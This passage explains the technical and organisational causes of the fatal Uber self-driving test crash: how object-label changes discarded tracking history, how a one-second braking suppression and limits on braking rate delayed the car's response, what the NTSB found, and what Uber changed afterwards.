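The system could have tracked the woman's movement even with the wrong labels. Suppose a sensor measures an object 6 m, 5 m and then 4 m from the car's lane, at one-second intervals. Whatever the object is, it will reach the lane in about four more seconds if it keeps moving at the same speed. If the label changes at the third measurement and the system ignores the first two, it has only one position and can't calculate a speed. Ignoring old positions can make sense if the sensors have started tracking a different object, but here the system discarded the best evidence of where she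 was going each time it changed her label.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but another hand-set rule delayed its response. Uber was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. It did not warn the operator when this second began. Afterwards, it could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

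The delay probably mattered less than the late recognition. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking of 7 m/s². By a rough calculation, if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before the crash, it would have hit her at about 35 mph under that limit, or about 23 mph under the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted later. To avoid the collision by braking, the system would have needed to predict her path earlier.

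The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators. The system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, but always with a person who could take over, so those trips provided little evidence of what the system would do alone.

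The car also had an independent automatic emergency braking system from Volvo, its manufacturer, that could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own system was driving, because the radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed for which Volvo's pedestrian detection was meant to work.

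After the crash, Uber made its system keep an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake without the one-second delay. It also worked with Volvo so that both companies' systems could run together. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the newer software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked early enough to avoid her. Because both the classification and the rules had improved, the simulation doesn't show whether the new rules would have saved her if her classification had kept changing.
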